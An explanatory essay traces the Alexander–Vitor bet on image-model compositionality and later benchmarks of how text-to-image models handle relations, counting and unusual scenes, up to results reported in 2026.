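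Surge AI, a company that pays people to label data and evaluate AI models, asked ten of its raters to judge the Imagen pictures. Nine approved the best cat picture. They split five to five on the best llama, because some doubted that the globe near its rump was a bell or that it was attached to the llama. No rater thought any of the robots looked like a farmer. The raters also did not think the robot was inside a cathedral, and most of the basketballs looked more orange than red.

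In a further test, twenty raters compared Imagen's pictures with DALL-E 2's without knowing which were which. They preferred Imagen's on three prompts and DALL-E 2's on two, including the farmer prompt. This result is a problem for Alexander's score and for his broader claim that Imagen was a significant improvement.

Alexander withdrew the claim. He wrote in the retraction, reproduced in Scene Wiki's *Edwin Chen*, that most people thought one or two of the prompts had succeeded. Marcus had suggested in a headline that Google had "snookered" Alexander. Alexander replied in *Open Thread 242* that Google had run the prompts exactly as he asked and that any fault was his own. He still thought that Imagen provided "some evidence" for scaling, though he granted that Marcus had a point about how little five examples can establish.

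Forecasters expected the bet to be won soon. On Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), 85 forecasters gave a 90% chance that a model would succeed in 2023, as judged by Edwin Chen, who ran Surge AI's evaluations. Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, still put the chance at 62% while they waited for his verdict.

Chen (2024), in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, reported that neither model had won the bet. DALL-E 3 passed two of the five prompts and Midjourney passed none. DALL-E 3 got 11 of its 50 pictures right (22%), and would almost certainly have won if those successes had been spread evenly over the prompts. But all 11 came from the cat and farmer prompts, and the 30 pictures for the other three all failed. The key was never in the raven's mouth, and the bell was never on the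 llama's tail. OpenAI had released DALL-E 3 within the year or two that Alexander predicted, but it had not solved "all of these problems".

Two of the fox pictures came close. Chen asked people who had not seen the prompt to describe them. In one picture, they saw a fox in lipstick floating beside the astronaut. In the other, the astronaut was holding the fox, but what should have been lipstick looked to them like a cherry or a tongue.

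In *2023 prediction evaluations*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz had objected to this kind of test when Surge AI used it on Imagen, because asking whether people can work out the prompt from the picture is stricter than asking whether the picture fits the prompt. He agreed that Imagen had not won, but he expected Chen to be hard to satisfy, and he had bet against a win in 2023 when the Manifold price was about 71%. The forecasters who lost were therefore predicting how strictly Chen would judge as well as how capable the technology would be.

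By late 2024 the result depended on who judged the images. Alexander gave Imagen 3 three passes. A forum user accepted the fox's lipstick and counted four. That user had generated at most four images per prompt instead of ten. Either score would have been enough to win the bet, but Alexander could not reach Chen for a ruling, so he waited for the deadline.

Alexander reported that GPT-4o's pictures from 1 June 2025 satisfied all five prompts on the first try, and Gwern agreed that he had clearly won the bet. The only doubt was about the basketball, which Gwern was willing to call red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. People routinely allow for the light in a scene when they judge an object's colour. Even if the basketball picture had been ruled a failure, Alexander would have had four passes, one more than he needed.

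Alexander wrongly gave GPT-4o's release date as May 2025, though the error doesn't affect the bet. OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024 but took more than ten months to make its image generation available (Willison, 2025, *Introducing 4o Image Generation*). OpenAI's launch post, also titled *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), is dated 25 March 2025.

Vitor conceded, but complained about how Alexander had behaved. Alexander had written in his 2025 post that "we agreed" to let robots stand in for humans. A few days later, he apologised in *Open Thread 390*. He acknowledged that he had slightly shifted the terms, and had announced, retracted and re-announced his victory, all without consulting Vitor. DALL-E 3 could already draw people, so the use of robots affected only Alexander's failed 2022 claim of victory.

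### Marcus's answer in 2025

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet and that GPT-4o was markedly better than DALL-E 2. He objected to the opening sentence of Alexander's post, which said the bet was about whether AI would "master image compositionality". He argued that success on five prompts does not establish a general ability.

He thought published prompts were especially poor evidence because they can end up in a model's training data, and a company can produce extra examples to fix any known failure. Alexander replied that GPT-4o did equally well on other prompts of about the same difficulty. Marcus himself had supplied one example, a nightclub scene in which GPT-4o correctly gave a scientist a blue frisbee to hold and put a red basketball on it. The earlier gradings also count against contamination as the main explanation. The five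 prompts had been public for a year and a half when DALL-E 3 failed three of them and Midjourney failed them all.

A new prompt gave Marcus better evidence. He asked for five characters in a row on a stage, in a fixed order: a person with one arm, a dog with five legs, a three-headed bear, a child with a donkey in its arms, and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. GPT-4o failed all four times. In the first picture, the man had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel.

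The stage prompt has at least seven unusual requirements, counting the order of the characters as one. A program that met each of them 80% of the time, independently, would get the whole picture right only 21% of the time and fail four times in a row about 39% of the time. GPT-4o's four failures are therefore consistent with some grasp of how parts combine, but they show that it fell well short of mastery, because a person could check the picture against the list and correct it.

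Alexander had found much the same limit. In his victory post he asked GPT-4o for a fox wearing lipstick, with a red basketball under its arm, reading a newspaper with a specified headline, while a raven on its shoulder held a key in its mouth. GPT-4o could not get it quite right. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, though he admitted he could not prove the comparison and that the prompt stays available to the model the whole time.

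Alexander proposed a system that draws part of the picture, checks the prompt and then continues. He thought the necessary planning skills might emerge from scaling and training, or that engineers might add them by hand. The second possibility is closer to Marcus's position than anything the bet required. But Alexander attributed the failures to a limit on how much the model could handle at once, while Marcus attributed them to a weakness inherent in large language models.

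Marcus predicted that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, and offered Alexander a new bet. Alexander did not take it up in his open-thread reply. The closest later equivalent is a Manifold prediction market, *In 2028, will Gary Marcus still be able to get LLMs to …*, which is about chatbots rather than images. It resolves to yes if Marcus, or someone in his role, can find three very obvious questions that an average teenager could answer but a leading chatbot gets wrong at least half the time. Traders put the chance at 43%, and Alexander's forecast on nearly the same question was 30%.

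## How later image models did on the same kinds of prompt

The bet tested five prompts, but a broader comparison had existed since May 2022, when Google announced Imagen. The Imagen paper, *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022), introduced DrawBench, a set of about 200 prompts in 11 categories. One category consists of prompts from the note by Marcus and colleagues, including the pear in seven pieces and the quarter-sized pizza.

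### Imagen and DrawBench

Saharia and colleagues recruited 25 raters for each category, 275 in all. For each prompt, a rater saw two sets of eight randomly sampled pictures, one set from each model, and chose the set that better represented the prompt, or neither.

The raters clearly preferred Imagen to DALL-E 2 for matching the prompt in seven of the 11 categories, and for picture quality in all 11. Saharia and colleagues list colours, positions and quoted text among the categories where Imagen's lead was especially large, but not the category from Marcus, Davis and Aaronson's note.

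Raters' preference for one model's pictures is also weaker evidence than a judgment that the pictures match their prompts. If both models get every picture wrong, raters may still prefer the model that comes closer. DrawBench therefore cannot show how many of the note's prompts Imagen could draw correctly.

A second experiment bears more directly on why DALL-E 2 failed. Imagen's text encoder is T5-XXL, a language model that Google trained on text alone. Saharia and colleagues trained two image models of a billion parameters each, one using T5-XXL to encode the prompt and the other using CLIP. In all 11 categories of prompt, raters preferred the T5-XXL model for how well its images matched the prompt. On captions of ordinary photographs, the two models' automatic scores were nearly the same.

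This is roughly what one would expect if CLIP's training had taught it too little about how words combine. But T5-XXL is also far larger than CLIP's text encoder, with 4.6 billion parameters, and it learned from about 800 gigabytes of text, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of a different kind of training.

Saharia and colleagues also found that enlarging the text encoder helped more than enlarging the image model from 300 million to 2 billion parameters. However, they used CLIP's score to measure how well pictures matched prompts. CLIP handles word order poorly, so a higher score is little evidence of better attribute binding.

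In the discussion on *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do*, one participant took Imagen as strong support for the view that DALL-E 2's problems could be fixed with larger components, without a paradigm shift. Imagen offers some support for this, since Google added no grammar trees, but Google also changed the design. Imagen doesn't first generate a CLIP image embedding, as DALL-E 2 does, and its image model has access to the numbers representing every part of the prompt. When Saharia and colleagues compressed those numbers into a single summary, the results were noticeably worse.

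### The horse riding an astronaut

Imagen could draw an astronaut riding a horse, but it failed on "a horse riding an astronaut" in all four pictures that Marcus discussed in his May 2022 essay. The prompt came from DrawBench, which has a category for "conflicting" scenes. Saharia and colleagues acknowledged that both Imagen and DALL-E 2 struggled with scenes of this kind.

Several researchers on Twitter offered explanations for why Imagen hadn't drawn a horse riding an astronaut. Joscha Bach joked that it might have had the wrong training set. Luca Ambrogioni, a machine learning professor, suggested that it had acquired enough common sense to reject the request. Others wondered whether it had learned which arrangements are usual, or whether the labels on its training pictures were at fault. Then Behnam Neyshabur, a scientist at Google, found a more specific wording that did produce the image.

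Marcus argued that if Imagen could draw the scene, the only explanation for its failure was that it did not understand the original prompt.

Neyshabur's success shows that Imagen could draw the scene, but not that it ignored the grammar, because a strong expectation of the ordinary scene could have outweighed it. Suppose a model starts out treating the ordinary scene as 10,000 times as likely as the reverse. If the plain wording favours the reverse by 100 to 1, the ordinary scene is still 100 times as likely. If a more explicit wording favours the reverse by 100,000 to 1, the reverse becomes 10 times as likely as the ordinary scene. This model would behave as Imagen did, even though it takes some account of word order.

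Marcus's practical complaint still holds despite this objection. The original prompt is clear to an English speaker, and a model that draws the scene it would usually expect instead of the one clearly described is unreliable for unusual requests. But his suggestion that Imagen did something "a bit like keyword matching" needed other evidence.

Marcus's essay included an example from the DeWeese lab at Berkeley, which had asked Imagen for a red cone on top of a grey cube on top of a blue cylinder, with a green cube nearby. Imagen got the red cone and the green cube right, but it left out the grey cube and turned the blue cylinder into a cube. Blue cylinders are not especially strange, so strong expectations about the world are a less convincing explanation for these errors. Marcus acknowledged that Google had not let him try Imagen and that he was working from examples other people had released.

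In June 2025, Marcus tried the horse prompt on a newer model, Imagen 4, and again got four failures out of four (*Image generation*). Imagen 4 was much better at written text and came close on the coloured blocks, though it still mixed up their properties. It also failed to draw a watch showing 3:20. Watches in advertisements usually show 10:10, and Marcus found that image models do badly with almost any other time.

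OpenAI's o3 did better on some of Marcus's old examples. In case OpenAI had trained its models on his prompt for a horse riding an astronaut, Marcus asked ChatGPT for a tree on top of a monkey. It drew a tree growing out of the monkey, and made the same error again after acknowledging it.

### Two controlled studies of relations

Marcus, Davis and Aaronson wrote long prompts and judged the pictures themselves. Conwell and Ullman (2022), in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, used very short prompts and asked other people to judge. They made five prompts for each of 15 relations, such as "in", "under", "pushing" and "helping", by picking random pairs from a list of 12 objects and agents. One of the 75 prompts was "a box on a knife".

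DALL-E 2 drew 18 pictures for each prompt. Each of 169 participants looked at the pictures for ten prompts and selected the ones that matched. On average, they selected 22% of the pictures. The rate was 28% for relations that involved an agent and 17% for purely physical ones, and it was not significantly above 50% for any relation.

The rates also varied widely within a relation. Participants accepted 87% of the pictures for "a child touching a bowl" but 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana". Conwell and Ullman argued that a system that understood "touching" would not depend so heavily on what was touching what, and that DALL-E 2's successes were probably due in large part to familiar scenes in its training data. Because they used random prompts and independent judges, their results are better evidence for Marcus's view than the horse example was.

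Fu, Lee and colleagues repeated the study with DALL-E 3 in *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025). They had to reword 25 of the 75 prompts to satisfy OpenAI's content rules, so it was not an exact rerun. DALL-E 3 did better on every relation. For "in", "on" and "near", participants accepted over 80% of the pictures, up from under 40%.

Fu and colleagues then took 30 prompts and swapped the roles, so that "a tiger chasing a rabbit" became "a rabbit chasing a tiger". DALL-E 3 did significantly worse on the reversed prompts. The drop was large for "in", "on" and "chasing", where the swap calls for a different and usually odder picture. There was almost no drop for "near" and "touching", which describe the same scene either way, since a cup near a spoon is also a spoon near a cup.

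Fu and colleagues suspected that the reversed scenes were rare in the training data. They used GPT-3 to estimate each sentence's probability and compared it with how often people accepted the pictures. The correlation was 0.09, which is detectable but accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Either rarity explains little of the problem, or the probability of a sentence is a poor guide to how often a scene appears in pictures.

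They also wrote 60 prompts that combined two relations, such as "a spoon tied to a box, with the box near a cylinder". DALL-E 3 handled a few combinations well, including "in" used twice, but did poorly on most.

### What changed in the models

OpenAI trained DALL-E 3 mostly on detailed captions written by another AI model. A typical web caption doesn't mention which object is on the left or which one is blue, so an image model can ignore such details with little effect on its training error. When captions regularly include them, ignoring them increases that error.

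A language model normally expands the user's prompt before DALL-E 3 draws the image. Fu and colleagues switched this step off, so the improvement they measured came from DALL-E 3 itself. GPT-4o's image generator, released in March 2025, makes pictures within the language model instead of passing a finished caption to a separate program.

In an informal experiment in November 2024, Marcus and Davis asked ChatGPT for 17 pictures of things with unusual, missing or labelled parts. ChatGPT still passed image requests to DALL-E 3 at the time. They allowed three tries for each picture and explained the mistake after each failure. ChatGPT got 13 of the 17 wrong on every try. When they asked for a violin with no bridge, ChatGPT's text described the request correctly, but the violin in the picture had a bridge.

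In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, Davis (2025) tried the same 17 prompts in July 2025, after the change, and only four failed. He gives the earlier number of failures as 11, not 13. The violin now had no bridge, and a rabbit meant to have four ears had four. But a plane that should have had eagle's wings instead of its own had both. A bicycle that should have had no wheels kept one at first, and two rounds of correction did not fix its chain.

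Davis was the only judge, and one conversation per prompt is a small sample. Even so, a drop from 11 or 13 failures to four is large. The new design may not explain all of the improvement, because OpenAI could have changed the model's size and training data at the same time.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

No rerun of the note's fourteen prompts on a current model has turned up, and Davis's list of experiments included none as of May 2026. The best evidence of how current models would do comes from larger tests of the same skills.

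GenEval, a test from 2023, has 553 short prompts about one or two objects and their colours, numbers and positions. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) had people judge the pictures that eight models made from these prompts. They also wrote 800 harder prompts, which make up the GenEval 2 test, and had people judge pictures for a sample of them. Each GenEval 2 prompt has three to ten elements ("three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five), and a picture passes only if every element is right.

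| Model | GenEval: prompts right (%) | GenEval 2: elements right (%) | GenEval 2: whole prompts right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5 | 33.7 | 2.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 56.6 | 45.3 | 4.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 92.8 | 69.7 | 19.0 |
| FLUX.1 dev | 95.3 | 80.4 | 29.5 |
| Qwen-Image | 94.8 | 85.3 | 35.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 96.7 | 84.4 | 32.3 |

(For all but the first two models, a language model had expanded the prompts.)

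By 2025, the best models had nearly mastered simple prompts of the "red cube, blue cube" kind. GenEval's automatic scorer understated this progress. It relies partly on CLIP to check colours, and it scored Gemini's pictures as much as 17.7 points lower than people did. *EPIC* (2026), a paper on steering image generators, reports that GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of 227 pictures that GenEval had rejected.

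The low scores for whole prompts in GenEval 2 come largely from errors adding up. If Qwen-Image got each element right 85.3% of the time, independently of the others, it would get about 38% of whole prompts right, close to the actual 35.8%. It drew the requested objects 99% of the time but put them in the right relative positions only 60% of the time. On average, FLUX.1 dev, Qwen-Image, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Bagel also had trouble with counting, even though no number in the test is higher than seven, and with verbs such as "chasing". They almost never got everything right on the longest prompts.

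GenEval 2 builds its prompts from a template that doesn't allow negation, so it cannot show whether models have improved on prompts like the one about the couple without umbrellas. Marcus and Davis cite a study by Conwell, Rupert Tawiah-Quashie and Ullman that found DALL-E 3 unreliable with numbers, relations and some kinds of negation. Davis's violin and bicycle examples come closest to a later test, but their results conflict.

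The most recent results, from October 2026, are in *GenOlympiad*, for which Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) collected 801 prompts they expected to be very hard for the best models. They include requests for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun and for 23 dice that add up to 131. An AI judge marks the relevant objects in each picture, and a short program then checks the requirements. On a sample of 365 questions, this procedure agreed with human judges 95% of the time.

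The strict score is the percentage of prompts for which a picture meets every requirement:

| System | Counting and precision | Space and 3D | Working something out first | Scenes contrary to common sense | All nine categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 13.2 | 18.4 | 6.5 | 23.0 | 14.9 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 17.1 | 11.2 | 38.1 | 27.8 | 23.9 |
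| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.3 | 12.5 | 55.8 | 33.0 | 33.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 40.8 | 26.7 | 58.4 | 38.4 | 40.5 |

GPT-Image-1, OpenAI's name for the GPT-4o image generator, won the bet for Alexander. OpenAI's score has almost tripled since that model. Google's Nano Banana Pro, from 2025, did best among the dedicated image models, ahead of the newer GPT-Image-2.5 and Nano Banana 2.

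The totals are low mostly because of the choice of prompts, as Bowman would have predicted. GPT-Image-2 scored 10.2 on GenOlympiad, but Hu and colleagues mention that it scored 74.6 under strict scoring on GenExam, a test based on school and university subjects. The differences between systems and between categories are more informative than the totals.

### How much of the gain came from scale

Companies rarely publish the sizes of their best image models, so the direct evidence on the effect of size comes from weaker ones. Hu and colleagues tested three versions of an open model called Sana, with 0.6, 1.6 and 4.8 billion parameters. The models' strict scores were 1.2, 1.4 and 1.0, so an eightfold increase in size did not raise the score. However, a difference would be hard to detect with scores this close to zero, and Hu and colleagues warn that their test is not very informative about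 weaker models.

Comparing original and rewritten prompts gives a cleaner test because the image model stays the same. In tests by Kamath and colleagues, FLUX.1 dev got 15.3% of the GenEval 2 prompts right in their original wording and 29.5% after GPT-4o expanded them. On GenOlympiad, rewriting by GPT-5.6 Sol raised GPT-Image-2.5's score from 14.9 to 33.0. PromptEnhancer-32B, a smaller model made for rewriting prompts, raised it only to 15.1.

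GPT-5.6 Sol helped most on prompts where the hard part was working out what to draw. For example, it can choose 23 numbers that add up to 131 and put them in the prompt, so the image model only has to copy them. On prompts about space and 3D, the strict score fell from 18.4 to 12.5. A better description doesn't help much if the image model can't arrange objects as described.

Scale probably contributed, but much of its effect may have come through better language models, as Imagen's results with a larger text encoder had suggested in 2022. Part of the gain also came from the methods engineers designed to connect those language models to image generation.

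Another approach is to check the picture and try again, much as Alexander had proposed. *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026) describes a system that can generate or edit a picture up to five times. The system scored 84.3 on GenEval 2's automatic measure. Kamath and colleagues had reported a score of 33.8 for Qwen-Image, using the original prompts and a single attempt at each. The measure averages an AI checker's confidence in each picture, so 84.3 does not mean that 84.3% of the pictures were right. The system appears to use the same kind of check to decide what to revise, which could inflate its score.

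The best results on GenOlympiad came from systems that are not image generators. GPT-6 Astra, a language model, wrote a web page whose code drew the picture. In code, each cube can be a separate item with its own colour and coordinates, which makes it easy to keep track of which one is red. The pictures were less attractive, averaging 4.61 out of 10 for looks against 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5, and most still broke at least one requirement.

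Both sides of the scaling dispute could cite this result as support. The code is an explicit symbolic description of the scene, which is close to what Marcus had said was missing, but it was written by a neural network that had learned to do so from data.
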